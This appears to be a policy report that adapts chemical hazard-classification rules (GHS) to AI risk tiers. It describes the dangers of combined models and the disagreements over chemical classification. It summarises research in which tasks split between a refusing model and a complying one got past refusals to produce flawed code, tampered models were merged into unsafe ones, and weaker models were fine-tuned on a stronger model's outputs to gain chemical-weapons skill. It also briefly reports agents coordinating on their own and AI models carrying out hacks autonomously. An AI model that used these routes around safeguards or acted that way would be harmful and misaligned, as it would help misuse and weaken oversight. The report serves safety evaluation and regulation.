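People combine models in four main ways: splitting a task between models, merging two models' parameters into one model, training one model on another's answers, and running many agents at once. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Splitting a task and running many agents resemble mixing chemicals because each model stays unchanged, while merging and training are closer to a chemical reaction because they produce a new model.

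### Splitting a task between two models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the first demonstration of this risk in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that mostly complied. In the main experiment, each pair had to write programs that worked but contained a chosen security flaw. They used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, and had GPT-4 judge the results.

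The capable model in the pairs below was Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best. It never succeeded alone, because it almost always refused.

| Weaker model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

The weaker models were also tested alone with the work split into two stages, and the table gives the better of their two results. Splitting the work therefore doesn't explain the gains by itself. The jump from 3% to 43% is the largest, though, and Mixtral's gain is small enough to be partly chance. Mistral and Mixtral were also hardly safe alone, since each succeeded about a quarter of the time.

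Other tasks gave similar results. When the researchers asked for explicit images in unrealistic settings, a pair of image models succeeded 30% of the time, while neither model exceeded 2% alone. On 130 hacking tasks, the best pair succeeded 22% of the time, against 11% for the better of its two models alone. The models are now old, and the tasks were mostly synthetic. The researchers also did not try very hard to break the capable models' refusals, which might have worked better than combining models for some tasks.

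These experiments mainly show that refusals protect less than a test of one model suggests. With its refusals off, Claude 3 Opus could probably have written the flawed programs by itself. If a record gave the bare model and the system separate tiers, the bare model's tier would therefore already reflect the danger. The system's tier would be too low because it doesn't account for users' access to other models.

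### When neither model has the whole skill

Two models could also be dangerous together when neither could do the task alone, even without safeguards. Suppose a harmful task has two independent steps. Model A succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second 5% of the time. Model B succeeds at the first 5% of the time and at the second 90% of the time. Someone who uses only one of them finishes the task in

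0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of attempts

Someone who gives the first step to A and the second to B finishes it in

0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of attempts

If the dangerous tier starts at a 50% success rate, each model is far below it and the pair is far above it.

The GHS additivity formula would miss this risk. It leaves out ingredients presumed harmless, so two models that are not in a dangerous tier always add up to zero. Counting each model's 4.5% would hardly help, because adding the two rates gives 9% and independent action gives 8.8%. Both methods assume that each ingredient could do the harm by itself, but A and B do different parts of the job, and the success rates of the parts multiply.

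The gap grows with the number of steps. If the task had ten steps and each model was good at a different five, either model alone would finish about once in 5.4 million attempts, while the pair would finish 35% of the time.

The 81% figure assumes that the user knows which model to use for each step. A user who tossed a coin at each step would finish 23% of attempts, and losing information between the models would lower any of these figures. A single model could also compensate for its weakness by retrying. With 36 independent attempts, A alone would have about an 81% chance of finishing at least once. Retrying might be practical for writing code, where a failed attempt does little harm, but a failed break-in can alert the defenders.

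*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, if it requires a combination of abilities that neither has in full. The proof uses a deliberately minimal example with three capabilities, so it shows that such cases can exist but not how common they are.

A better calculation would use each model's score on each step. If developers published these scores, anyone could multiply the best available scores for each step without running the models together. For A and B, this gives 81%. This would only be a first check, because real steps often depend on one another and testers may divide a task differently from the people who misuse it.

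### Merging two models into one

Developers can merge models by combining their parameters, for example by averaging each pair of corresponding numbers. Merging requires no further training, so trying to combine the skills of two specialist models this way takes little compute.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested what happens to safety skills when models are merged. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small open-weight model, to grade how harmful medical requests were on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests even when users disguised them. They then merged the two versions using four standard methods.

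| Model | Harm graded correctly | Disguised harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Version trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Version trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Average of the two scores | 38.9% | 44.4% |
| Merged models | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% |

Averaging would have predicted both results poorly. The merged models kept most of the refusals but graded harm less accurately than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. A tester who checked only refusals would have concluded that the merge had worked well.

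The likely reason is that training to refuse had changed the parameters in each layer four to five times as much, so those changes dominated the merged model. The refusal-trained version had also seen about 29 times as many examples. When Choudhary and colleagues trained both versions on equal amounts of data, three of the four methods still left grading at 10.5% or less. The fourth raised it to 20%, but refusals fell to 29%. These results come from one very small model and one pair of skills, so the exact figures probably won't apply to others.

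There is less evidence that ordinary merging creates dangerous knowledge. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended finished models with their base models in varying proportions. One model's score for hazardous knowledge stayed between 60% and 62% throughout, although the blends became less safe on a test of toxic language. The paper argues that any such blend is at least as safe as the base model, which people can already download. This seems reasonable for a model and its own base, since testers can check both, but it would be a poor assumption for two specialist models with different training.

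Deliberate tampering is a greater concern. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary merged models gave harmful answers to between 1.9% and 24% of harmful requests, about as often as the parent models they were made from. When the researchers had tampered with the parents, the merged models did so 72% to 85% of the time. Some tampered parents were already less safe alone, with one answering 26% of harmful requests harmfully against 3% for the original, so a careful tester might have become suspicious, but for others the difference was small.

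### Training one model on another's answers

A model can also pass on part of its capability through its answers. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained four open-weight models on a stronger model's answers to harmless questions, then tested them on eight tasks about chemical weapons. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

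gap recovered = (score after − score before) / (stronger model's score − score before)

An open-weight model that scored 1 before training and 1.8 afterwards would have closed 40% of the gap to a stronger model that scored 3. In the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B closed 39% of the gap and the smallest model closed 25%. Training on textbooks or on a model's own answers brought little or no improvement, so the gain came from the stronger model.

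The stronger model's safeguards still had some effect. In a separate comparison, training on its answers to harmful questions closed 51% of the gap, compared with 34% for harmless ones. But the choice of stronger model mattered more. Training on harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71% of Llama's gap with the older model.

Another AI model graded the instructions, and nobody carried them out in a laboratory. The grader's preferences matched those of human experts 88% of the time, but it lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. The results are therefore stronger evidence of improvement in the written answers than of a greater ability to make a weapon.

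Once an open-weight model has been trained on a stronger model's answers, it works without the stronger model, so a tester can examine it like any other fine-tuned model. The original open-weight model is harder to classify, because its worst-case tier may become too low when another company releases a stronger model to train it with. Its developer should therefore repeat the worst-case test with answers from the strongest models now on sale.

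### Running many agents at once

A test of one agent gives little idea of what someone could do with 10,000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, about that many agents took 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. They sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, 1,300 times the limit for a single run in AISI's tests on a simulated company network.

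However, the result does not show that different models can do more together. All the agents that searched for the proof ran on one unreleased model, which OpenAI replaced with a further-trained version during the project. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, put the finished proof into a form a computer could check. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a single agent or with a team of mixed models, so it is unclear how much the teamwork added.

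OpenAI's staff also helped by moving agents from other problems, giving them the solution to a related problem that nearly 100 agents had already solved, and passing useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

A team of identical agents is more like a large quantity of one chemical than a mixture. A chemical's hazard category does not depend on its quantity, but an AI tier should specify how many agents the testers ran. Adding agents does not always improve results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that coordinating agents helped less when a single agent already performed well, and made results worse when the coordination did not suit the task.

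Teams may also behave worse than their members. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) cites Hammond, Chan and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) for the concern that several simple systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with capabilities and goals that none of them has alone. *Worse Together* (2026) cites the same work on the danger that conflict or poor coordination between agents could cause a catastrophe. Its own experiments showed a milder harm, in which giving each user a separate agent could make the whole group's results worse.

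Some evidence suggests that ethical behaviour can also suffer when models work together. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a study of models trained to follow the principles Anthropic sets for Claude. Organizations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did, but performed worse on ethical criteria. Neither this study nor the similar ones the paper reviews established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so working together may have worsened existing faults instead of creating new ones.

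How a team of agents behaves depends on its arrangement as well as its members. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which agents took their turns changed the outcome dramatically, even when all of them were told to follow the same standards. Agents may also change the arrangement themselves. In a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised, according to *Norms at a Price* (2026).

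### Which mixture rules still work?

Testing the whole system first is the most useful of the GHS's mixture rules for AI, because it does not depend on any theory of how models interact. The result should apply only to the arrangement tested, including the model versions, their tools, the number of agents and the order in which they work. Unlike in most of the GHS, a mild result for the whole system should not override the evidence about its parts, because a user may be able to remove the most dangerous model and run it alone. Each model's own tier should stay on record whatever the system test finds.

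For AI, the available information on synergy that a classifier has to consider should include models' scores on each step of an attack. If a developer's model scores 90% on the first step and a competitor has published a score of 90% for its own model on the second, the developer has enough reason to test the two models together.

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) supports keeping the rule that lowering a tier requires more evidence. Merging a fine-tuned model with its earlier version reduced harmful answers in most of the 11 categories tested, but some did not improve, and the best method varied by model. A company that wants a lower tier for a merged model should have to show an improvement in every danger that the lower tier covers. The same should apply when it adds a second model to monitor the first, and testers should attack the two together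 before the monitor counts towards a lower tier.

The ingredient percentages that chemical suppliers declare would mean little for AI, because a small model can supply the one step that a much larger model refuses to do. For the same reason, regulators should not copy the rule that lets classifiers ignore most ingredients below 1%. A statement of what has and has not been tested would be more useful, such as "Tested alone and with two other models, in teams of up to 20 agents. Not tested in other combinations."

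### Who should classify a combination?

A company that sells a product built from several models should classify the product, just as a company that blends solvents classifies the blend. The seller chose the models and can test them together. It would need test results from its suppliers, including scores on each step, and should treat a model with no results as untested rather than safe. Anyone who merges models, or trains one on another's answers, has made a derived model and should classify it under the same rules as a fine-tuned one.

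These rules are much harder to apply when a private user sends part of a task to one company's model and the rest to another's. Nobody sells that combination, and each supplier may see only a harmless request. The EU's rule on modified models would not help, because the user has not modified either model.

Chemical suppliers reduce the risk of customers mixing dangerous products partly through warnings. Safety data sheets list incompatible materials, and bleach labels warn against adding acid. These warnings work because almost all users want to avoid poisoning themselves. But an attacker might use a public warning that two named models are dangerous together to choose which models to combine.

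Suppliers therefore have to do most of the work before release. Each developer should test its model in combination with a few other strong models, including a capable open-weight model that does not refuse harmful requests, and use the results to set the system's tier. An evaluator such as AISI, which tests models from several companies, could test pairs that no single developer can test without its competitors' help, and report any dangerous pair privately to both companies.

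Some hosting companies offer many developers' models through one account, so they may be able to see both halves of a split task. They could look for suspicious patterns, but they would have to monitor a lot of innocent work to do so. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers could check who their customers are, or limit advanced scientific help to vetted users. These measures would not stop someone who uses a company's model for the harmless half of a task and runs an open-weight model at home for the rest.

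### Are there too many combinations to test?

With 100 models, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three, before anyone varies the tools or the number of agents. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that nobody can test even one merged model on every possible input. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, goes further and argues that fixed risk categories suit AI poorly, because a model that seems low-risk in isolation may do serious harm as part of a larger process. Paz wants regulators to map how people, organizations and AI systems interact, but offers no data, and such a map would still have to show what each model can do.

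Testers can shorten the list by scoring each model separately on each step. For a two-step task and 100 models, that takes 200 sets of tests. They can then multiply the scores for each pair and run the whole task only with the pairs that come close to a threshold. Jones and colleagues' results suggest starting with the most capable partners. Four of their five weaker models wrote flawed programs most successfully with Claude 3 Opus, and the fifth did only one percentage point better with a smaller Claude model than with Opus.

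A shortlist like this will miss pairs whose danger does not show in either model's scores. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that such pairs can exist. It describes two families of agents, each agent safe alone on every input. A pair with one agent from each family is unsafe only if the two match. With 100 agents in each family, 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs would be unsafe, and a random sample of 50 pairs would have about a 61% chance of missing all of them.

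Models that companies develop independently are unlikely to match this way by accident, so a shortlist is a reasonable way to choose which to test together. It would offer less protection against someone who publishes two models designed to become dangerous when merged. A host that distributes merged models should therefore test the merged file, even if the parent models looked safe.

Every new release also creates new pairs of models, and Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use. A developer could do this at each three-monthly review by testing its model with only the strongest models released since the previous review.

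## Why do countries classify the same chemical differently, and how is that resolved?

The GHS gives countries the same criteria, but each country or supplier applies them to particular chemicals. Two authorities can both follow the GHS and still require different warnings for the same chemical, because they may have adopted different parts or editions of it, read different studies, or interpreted the same study differently. No international body can overrule either of them, so many disagreements last for years, and exporters follow the rules of the country they are selling to.

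### Countries can leave out parts of the system

Each country chooses which GHS hazard classes to adopt and which categories within each class, which the GHS calls the building-block approach. A country can choose differently for different sectors. Transport rules, for example, have not covered long-term health effects, because regulators do not expect the kind of exposure that causes them in transport.

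The United Nations text limits this freedom. A country may not change the cut-off values of a category it adopts. It must also adopt every more severe category in the same class, so for acute toxicity it can stop at Category 4 but can't skip Category 3. It may merge neighbouring sub-categories, such as 1A and 1B for cancer, as long as the other categories keep their numbers. These rules come from the tenth edition and probably still apply.

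A substance that kills half the test animals at an oral dose of 3,000 mg/kg falls in Category 5 of the UN text, with the warning "May be harmful if swallowed". OSHA adopted only four categories, the last of which ends at 2,000 mg/kg, so the American label carries no warning about swallowing it. The omission probably does little harm in a workplace, since a 70-kilogram person would have to swallow 210 grams to get the same dose.

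American suppliers still have to count the substance when they calculate the toxicity of a mixture. Suppose a product is 80% this substance, 10% a solvent with an ATE of 400 mg/kg, and 10% water:

100 / ATEmix = 80/3,000 + 10/400 ≈ 0.0517

ATEmix ≈ 1,935 mg/kg

The product is in Category 4, and its label must read "Harmful if swallowed". If the sum left out the first ingredient, the result would be 4,000 mg/kg and the product would not need that warning.

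In March 2023 the EU also added hazard classes that the GHS lacks, according to the American Coatings Association. Two cover chemicals that disrupt hormones, one for human health and one for the environment, and others cover chemicals that persist in the environment. The UN sub-committee set up a working group to consider whether the GHS needs them too.

These differences are the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows which blocks a country uses can predict them. Yazid, Goh and Mokhtar (2020) observe in *Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System* that countries have in practice chosen almost the same blocks. They see more serious problems in the choice of data and in expert judgement.

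### Countries follow different editions

National laws are slow to follow the UN's revisions, which come out every two years. OSHA's *International Programs* explains that the United States based its 2012 standard on the third edition and moved mainly to the seventh in 2024. By then the seventh edition was seven years old, and the UN had published three more.

Canada and Australia are in a similar position. The United Nations reports that Canada moved from the fifth edition to the seventh, with some provisions from the eighth, and gave suppliers until December 2025 to comply. Australia has required the seventh since January 2023. Safe Work Australia's *Adoption of GHS 7* explains that suppliers there did not have to relabel existing products, but their data sheets had to meet the new rules. A drum could therefore have a label based on the third edition and a data sheet based on the seventh.

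An old edition of the GHS can lack a whole hazard class. Datacor's *GHS Implementation by Country* (2023) lists Argentina as using the fifth edition, which lacks the class for desensitized explosives that the UN added in the sixth. According to the website GHS Pictograms (2026), no major jurisdiction had made the eleventh edition binding by May 2026, so a refrigerant that meets that edition's new criteria for global warming can still be sold without a warning about that hazard.

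### Different data and different judgement

Two countries that adopt the same building blocks and edition of the GHS can still classify a chemical differently, because the GHS does not specify which studies to use and even good studies vary in their results. Karmaus and colleagues found that a second rat test often puts a chemical in a different category, and that results varied more for stronger poisons. Two authorities that reach different classifications from different tests may both have applied the criteria correctly.

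*Observations* (Susa-Anderson, 2017), a set of slides from the consultancy ChemADVISOR, traces differences in how countries classified three chemicals. It compares the national classifications with those that governments had produced jointly in a UN pilot project.

One of the three was dicyclopentadiene. At a purity of 97% or more it melts at about 32°C, so it is usually solid at room temperature, while less pure grades are liquid. Japan and Thailand classified it as both a flammable liquid and a flammable solid, while other countries classified it only as a flammable liquid. The classifications differed partly because the authorities were describing different products with the same name.

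Japan and the pilot project also relied on data from different animals. Japan put dicyclopentadiene in Category 4 for acute oral toxicity, based on rat results of 346.5 to 590 mg/kg. The pilot project put it in Category 3, based on mouse data. Both classifications are defensible, since the GHS prefers rats for this test but lets experts choose the most appropriate species.

The classification for eye irritation depended more on judgement. Seven national or regional authorities had classified dicyclopentadiene as an eye irritant. The pilot's assessors found mostly very mild effects in the evidence, which disappeared within 24 hours, and decided not to classify it as one. Japan had relied on a rabbit result described as mild and on an older EU classification, while New Zealand had used an anonymous source that called the substance irritating. Several countries can therefore agree on a classification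 without several groups of experts having examined the evidence.

Borrowing a classification can also make a warning too weak. New Zealand classified dimethyltin dichloride as a skin and eye irritant because an unnamed company had done so. The pilot's assessors reviewed the animal tests and concluded that it was corrosive to skin and could seriously damage the eyes.

The pilot's assessors also appear to have made at least one mistake. New Zealand had put dibutyl phthalate in Category 5 based on a mouse result of 4,840 mg/kg. The assessors had the same result but left the chemical unclassified, on the grounds that Category 4 ends at 2,000 mg/kg. The United States led the work on this chemical, and Susa-Anderson thinks the assessors inadvertently applied the American rules, which have no Category 5, instead of the UN's.

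### How often do official lists agree?

Many governments publish lists of chemicals they have classified. UNITAR's *What is a safety data sheet (SDS)?*, a set of training slides from December 2025, gives the results of a survey:

| Country or region | Chemicals on the list | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 6,375 | No |
| New Zealand | About 4,800 | Yes |
| European Union | More than 4,700 entries | Yes |
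| Japan | About 3,300 | No |
| China | 2,828 | Yes |
| South Korea | 1,500 | Yes |
| Canada | 1,375 | Yes |
| Malaysia | 662 | Yes |

The lists overlap less than you would expect from their sizes. Susa-Anderson looked at 11 of them in 2017 and found no substance on all 11, though Indonesia's list had only six entries.

*Study on applying to Hazard Classification Criteria of Chemicals* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2020) compared the EU's harmonised list with those of two South Korean bodies, the Ministry of Environment and the Korea Occupational Safety and Health Agency (KOSHA). Of the 604 substances on all three lists, only nine (1.5%) were classified the same way for every hazard.

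| Hazards compared | Substances | All three lists agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All hazards | 604 | 1.5% |
| Physical | 150 | 42.7% |
| Environmental | 485 | 35.7% |
| Health | 602 | 3.5% |

The 1.5% figure is less alarming than it looks because a difference in any one hazard class counted as disagreement. If lists agreed 60% of the time on each of eight independent hazards, they would agree on all eight for only 1.7% of substances. Agreement on individual health hazards was higher, at 56% for cancer and 45% for acute oral toxicity, but only 22% for eye damage and irritation. A gap in one list also counted as disagreement, even if the authority had simply found no data.

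Agreement between the lists was high where classification depends on a measurement, such as the temperature at which a liquid's vapour can catch fire. The lists gave the same result for 71% of flammable liquids. Agreement was much lower for damage to particular organs, where the criteria leave more to expert judgement. Authorities also often take their classifications of physical hazards from the UN's list of dangerous goods for transport, which makes agreement on those hazards more likely.

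Little of the disagreement comes from differences between countries. In every health hazard class where Lee and colleagues could make both comparisons, the Korean ministry agreed more often with the EU than with the Korea Occupational Safety and Health Agency (KOSHA). For skin damage and irritation, it agreed with the EU 79% of the time and with KOSHA 39% of the time. The two Korean bodies had used different sources, prioritized them differently and updated their lists at different times, and some of the differences were errors.

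Yazid and colleagues compared the lists of the EU, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand for three serious hazards, starting from the 229 chemicals then on Malaysia's list. All four gave the same result for 54% of the chemicals compared for cancer, 66% for genetic mutations and 37% for reproductive harm.

These figures probably overstate how often the four authorities reached the same conclusions. Yazid and colleagues counted a chemical missing from a list as "not classified". Of the 77 chemicals on which all four agreed about cancer, 58 had no cancer classification anywhere, and some of those may have been missing from a list. The lists were also not independent. Malaysia's matched the EU's at least 98% of the time for each hazard, and Yazid and colleagues suggest that Malaysia, with limited technical resources, may have drawn on foreign lists.

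Comparing only chemicals that two authorities have both classified as carcinogens avoids the first problem. Susa-Anderson found 240 such substances on the EU and Japanese lists. The EU and Japan put 136 of them (57%) in the same category, while the EU was stricter for 65 and Japan for 39. Most of the differences were between Category 1B (presumed carcinogens) and Category 2 (suspected carcinogens). For cadmium cyanide and nickel carbonyl, however, Japan chose Category 1A (known human carcinogens) and the EU chose Category 2.

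Yazid and colleagues describe one such disagreement, over a boron compound. The EU classified it as a suspected carcinogen and as harmful to skin and eyes, while the Japanese government found no data and did not classify it. Because Japan's list is only guidance, one importer there could use the EU's warnings and another could leave them out, so a worker in a single factory might find two different labels on the same chemical.

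### Conflicting entries in the EU inventory

Suppliers also disagree with one another. According to UNITAR, the EU inventory holds more than 340,000 entries, of which only about 4,700 are harmonised. Most of the rest are suppliers' own classifications. Manufacturers and importers must notify ECHA of any hazardous substance they put on the market, whatever the quantity, and of any substance they have to register under REACH. They can do this alone or as a group.

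ECHA publishes the number of notifications for each hazard category (*Leveraging heterogeneous data from GHS toxicity annotations, molecular and protein target descriptors*), so anyone can see how suppliers' classifications differ. Some differences are legitimate, because one company's product may contain an impurity that another's doesn't. Others arise because one company has a study that its competitors haven't seen.

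Counting notifications is a poor way to decide which classification is right. If 200 importers copied an old classification and one manufacturer commissioned a new study, the manufacturer would be outnumbered but might well be correct. Companies may also have little expertise in classification. Lee and colleagues visited four Korean companies that blend chemicals and found that three replaced their suppliers' classifications with their own. Technicians usually made these decisions, without a specialist to help them.

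CLP has long required suppliers with conflicting entries to make every effort to agree on a single entry. The 2024 revision also requires suppliers to explain any classification milder than the most severe one on file, but they may still disagree.

Even a substance with a harmonised classification can have separate notifications from suppliers, as UNITAR's course shows with methanol.

### Glyphosate

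Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup and many other weedkillers, is a well-known case of expert bodies reaching opposite conclusions. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its experts found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence that glyphosate could damage DNA. IARC has its own categories, but Yazid and colleagues equate this one with Category 1B in the GHS.

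The European Food Safety Authority concluded in November 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify a cancer classification. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has also found it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

IARC relied on publicly available research, including studies of people who had used finished weedkillers, which contain ingredients besides glyphosate. The EU agencies assessed glyphosate itself and also had unpublished studies from manufacturers. The experts also disagreed about the evidence they shared. IARC gave weight to increases in tumours in some mouse and rat studies, while the EU agencies thought the increases were inconsistent and could be due to chance.

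ECHA's committee disagreed with IARC even though both assess only hazard. The common explanation for the dispute, that IARC assesses hazard and regulators assess risk, is therefore partial at best.

None of these bodies has authority over the others. In 2023, the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate until December 2033. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in June 2022 that the evidence did not adequately support the EPA's conclusion that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. The EPA withdrew its interim decision on glyphosate that September but did not change that conclusion. IARC's classification has remained in place alongside the regulators' conclusions.

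### Who can settle a disagreement?

An exporter must classify chemicals under the importing country's rules. NITE, the Japanese institute that publishes the government's classifications, warns in *Chemical Management* that a company using those classifications unchanged abroad may break the law there. A company that sells one solvent in ten countries may therefore need several different labels for it, which is one of the problems the GHS was supposed to solve.

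A government can impose a single classification within its own territory if its law allows it. The EU does so through harmonised classification. Australia has no mandatory list, and Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Laws* tells manufacturers and importers to treat the published lists as guidance only. A binding list ensures that labels for the same chemical match, but if the list misclassifies a chemical, all of that chemical's labels will be wrong.

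Authorities can also review the evidence together. KOSHA has run a project with other Korean bodies since 2011 to make their classifications agree. In 2016 they reviewed 69 chemicals and raised their agreement from 54% to 83%. By 2018 they had reached complete agreement on the physical hazards of 604 chemicals. Cancer hazards were much harder to agree on, and after a review of 34 chemicals in 2014, they agreed on only 21% of the classifications.

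The UN sub-committee decides when the criteria need changing, updates them, and publishes guidance on how to interpret them. This can prevent future disputes over ambiguous wording. But the sub-committee does not hear appeals about particular chemicals, so it could not have ruled on glyphosate.

### Why is there still no global list?

The obvious remedy would be a single international list of classified chemicals. In 2008 UNITAR showed the sub-committee four existing lists that classified toluene, a common solvent, differently, and asked whether the world needed a shared one. Discussions began the following year. In a survey summarized by the United Nations (2010), government and industry experts generally supported a list that would not be legally binding.

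In an early comparison, the sub-committee's experts looked at 89 substances on both the EU and Japanese lists and found none with identical classifications. The pilot project then tested whether governments could agree if they worked through the evidence together. The OECD coordinated the project, and ECHA led the work on dimethyltin dichloride, the United States on dibutyl phthalate and Russia on dicyclopentadiene.

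The governments reached non-binding agreement on all three, but drafting the reports took 18 to 20 months. Lee and colleagues estimate that a report on one chemical takes an average of about 38 days of work to write and five to review. At that rate, one person working 220 days a year would need about 920 years to cover as many chemicals as there are harmonised entries in the EU. A large international team could work faster and reuse existing national assessments, but somebody would have to pay for the work and keep the list up to date.

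Governments also worried about the legal effects. By 2017 most experts on the sub-committee supported a non-binding list, but others feared it would duplicate national work and affect their countries' legal obligations, according to UN papers that Susa-Anderson quotes. The European Commission was cautious about creating a global process alongside its own. These concerns are reasonable, because a company could cite the UN's classification in court against a stricter national one, even if the UN called its list non-binding.

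Progress has been slow since then. Canada and the United States presented a survey of existing lists in December 2021, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on the Globally Harmonized System* (2021). The work programme for 2025 and 2026 still referred only to "assessing the possible development" of a list. A shortage of UN staff and money then delayed the sub-committee's December 2025 session until July 2026, according to The Compliance Center's *UN Postpones the 49th Session of the GHS* (2025).

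The UN does maintain one list that UNITAR describes as legally binding, the dangerous goods list for transport, with about 2,373 entries. It shows that governments can accept a shared list when they have a strong enough reason, such as keeping ships and lorries moving across borders. But transport rules deal mainly with physical and short-term dangers, which are easier to agree on than whether a chemical causes cancer.

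Yazid and colleagues propose starting with chemicals that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. At the pilot's rate, one person would take about 29 years to cover the 147 chemicals in their comparison, and a team of ten would take about three. This would be more realistic than listing every chemical, and it would help countries that have too few toxicologists to do the work themselves. Each entry should name the studies behind it and record any dissent, so that a country that disagreed could see whether it had different evidence or had judged the same evidence differently.

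## Could countries and companies agree on AI tiers?

Countries could probably agree on which dangers to test for, and on where the worst tier begins, well before they agreed on what to do about a model in that tier. Their laws already cover similar dangers, but most of them identify the most dangerous models by the computation used in training, which is becoming a less reliable guide. Companies test for dangerous capabilities directly, but each has written its own definitions, so the same model could reach one company's biology threshold and miss another's.

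### Where the law draws the line

| Jurisdiction | Law or standard | What marks out the most dangerous models | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the European Commission | Duties since August 2025 |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Signed September 2025 |
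| New York | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Signed December 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act and its decree | At least 10²⁶ training operations | In force since January 2026 |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | No computation threshold; grades risk by a system's use, abilities and scale | Published September 2025 |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is in the EU's upper tier but below the American and Korean thresholds. Its tier can also depend on which operations a law counts. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would put the model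 over California's threshold.

California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three state laws have nearly identical definitions, but Illinois also requires large developers to hire outside auditors. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but this doesn't make one company's top tier equivalent to another's.

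China's framework is non-binding guidance. Chinese regulators do require companies to register many public chatbots before launch, but largely to control what the chatbots say.

There is more agreement about which dangers matter. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares six American state bills with the EU's Code of Practice and two voluntary frameworks. All six bills cover cyberattacks, serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most also cover loss of control over AI. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

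The bills set a high threshold for harm. California's law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It did not cover the first hacks that AI models carried out on their own (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, thinks the narrower approach was a mistake. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

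Congress has not passed a federal law to replace the state ones, although several drafts would. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Senate negotiators had a draft that would also override state laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models. The White House's June 2026 executive order created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) argues that this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

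### Is computation a good common measure?

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI could do. This made the American threshold look much less useful.

Under California's law, a model below the compute threshold is not a "frontier model", however capable it is. Anthropic would still have the general duties of a frontier developer if it had trained a model above the threshold, but it would not have to publish the report required for each new frontier model when it released a smaller one. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of those smaller models.

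During the debate over California's vetoed bill, critics warned that a fixed threshold might eventually capture routine AI development while missing smaller models trained more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Kaplan's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres. If a dangerous model takes less computation than governments expect, someone could train it in a centre too small for inspectors to watch.

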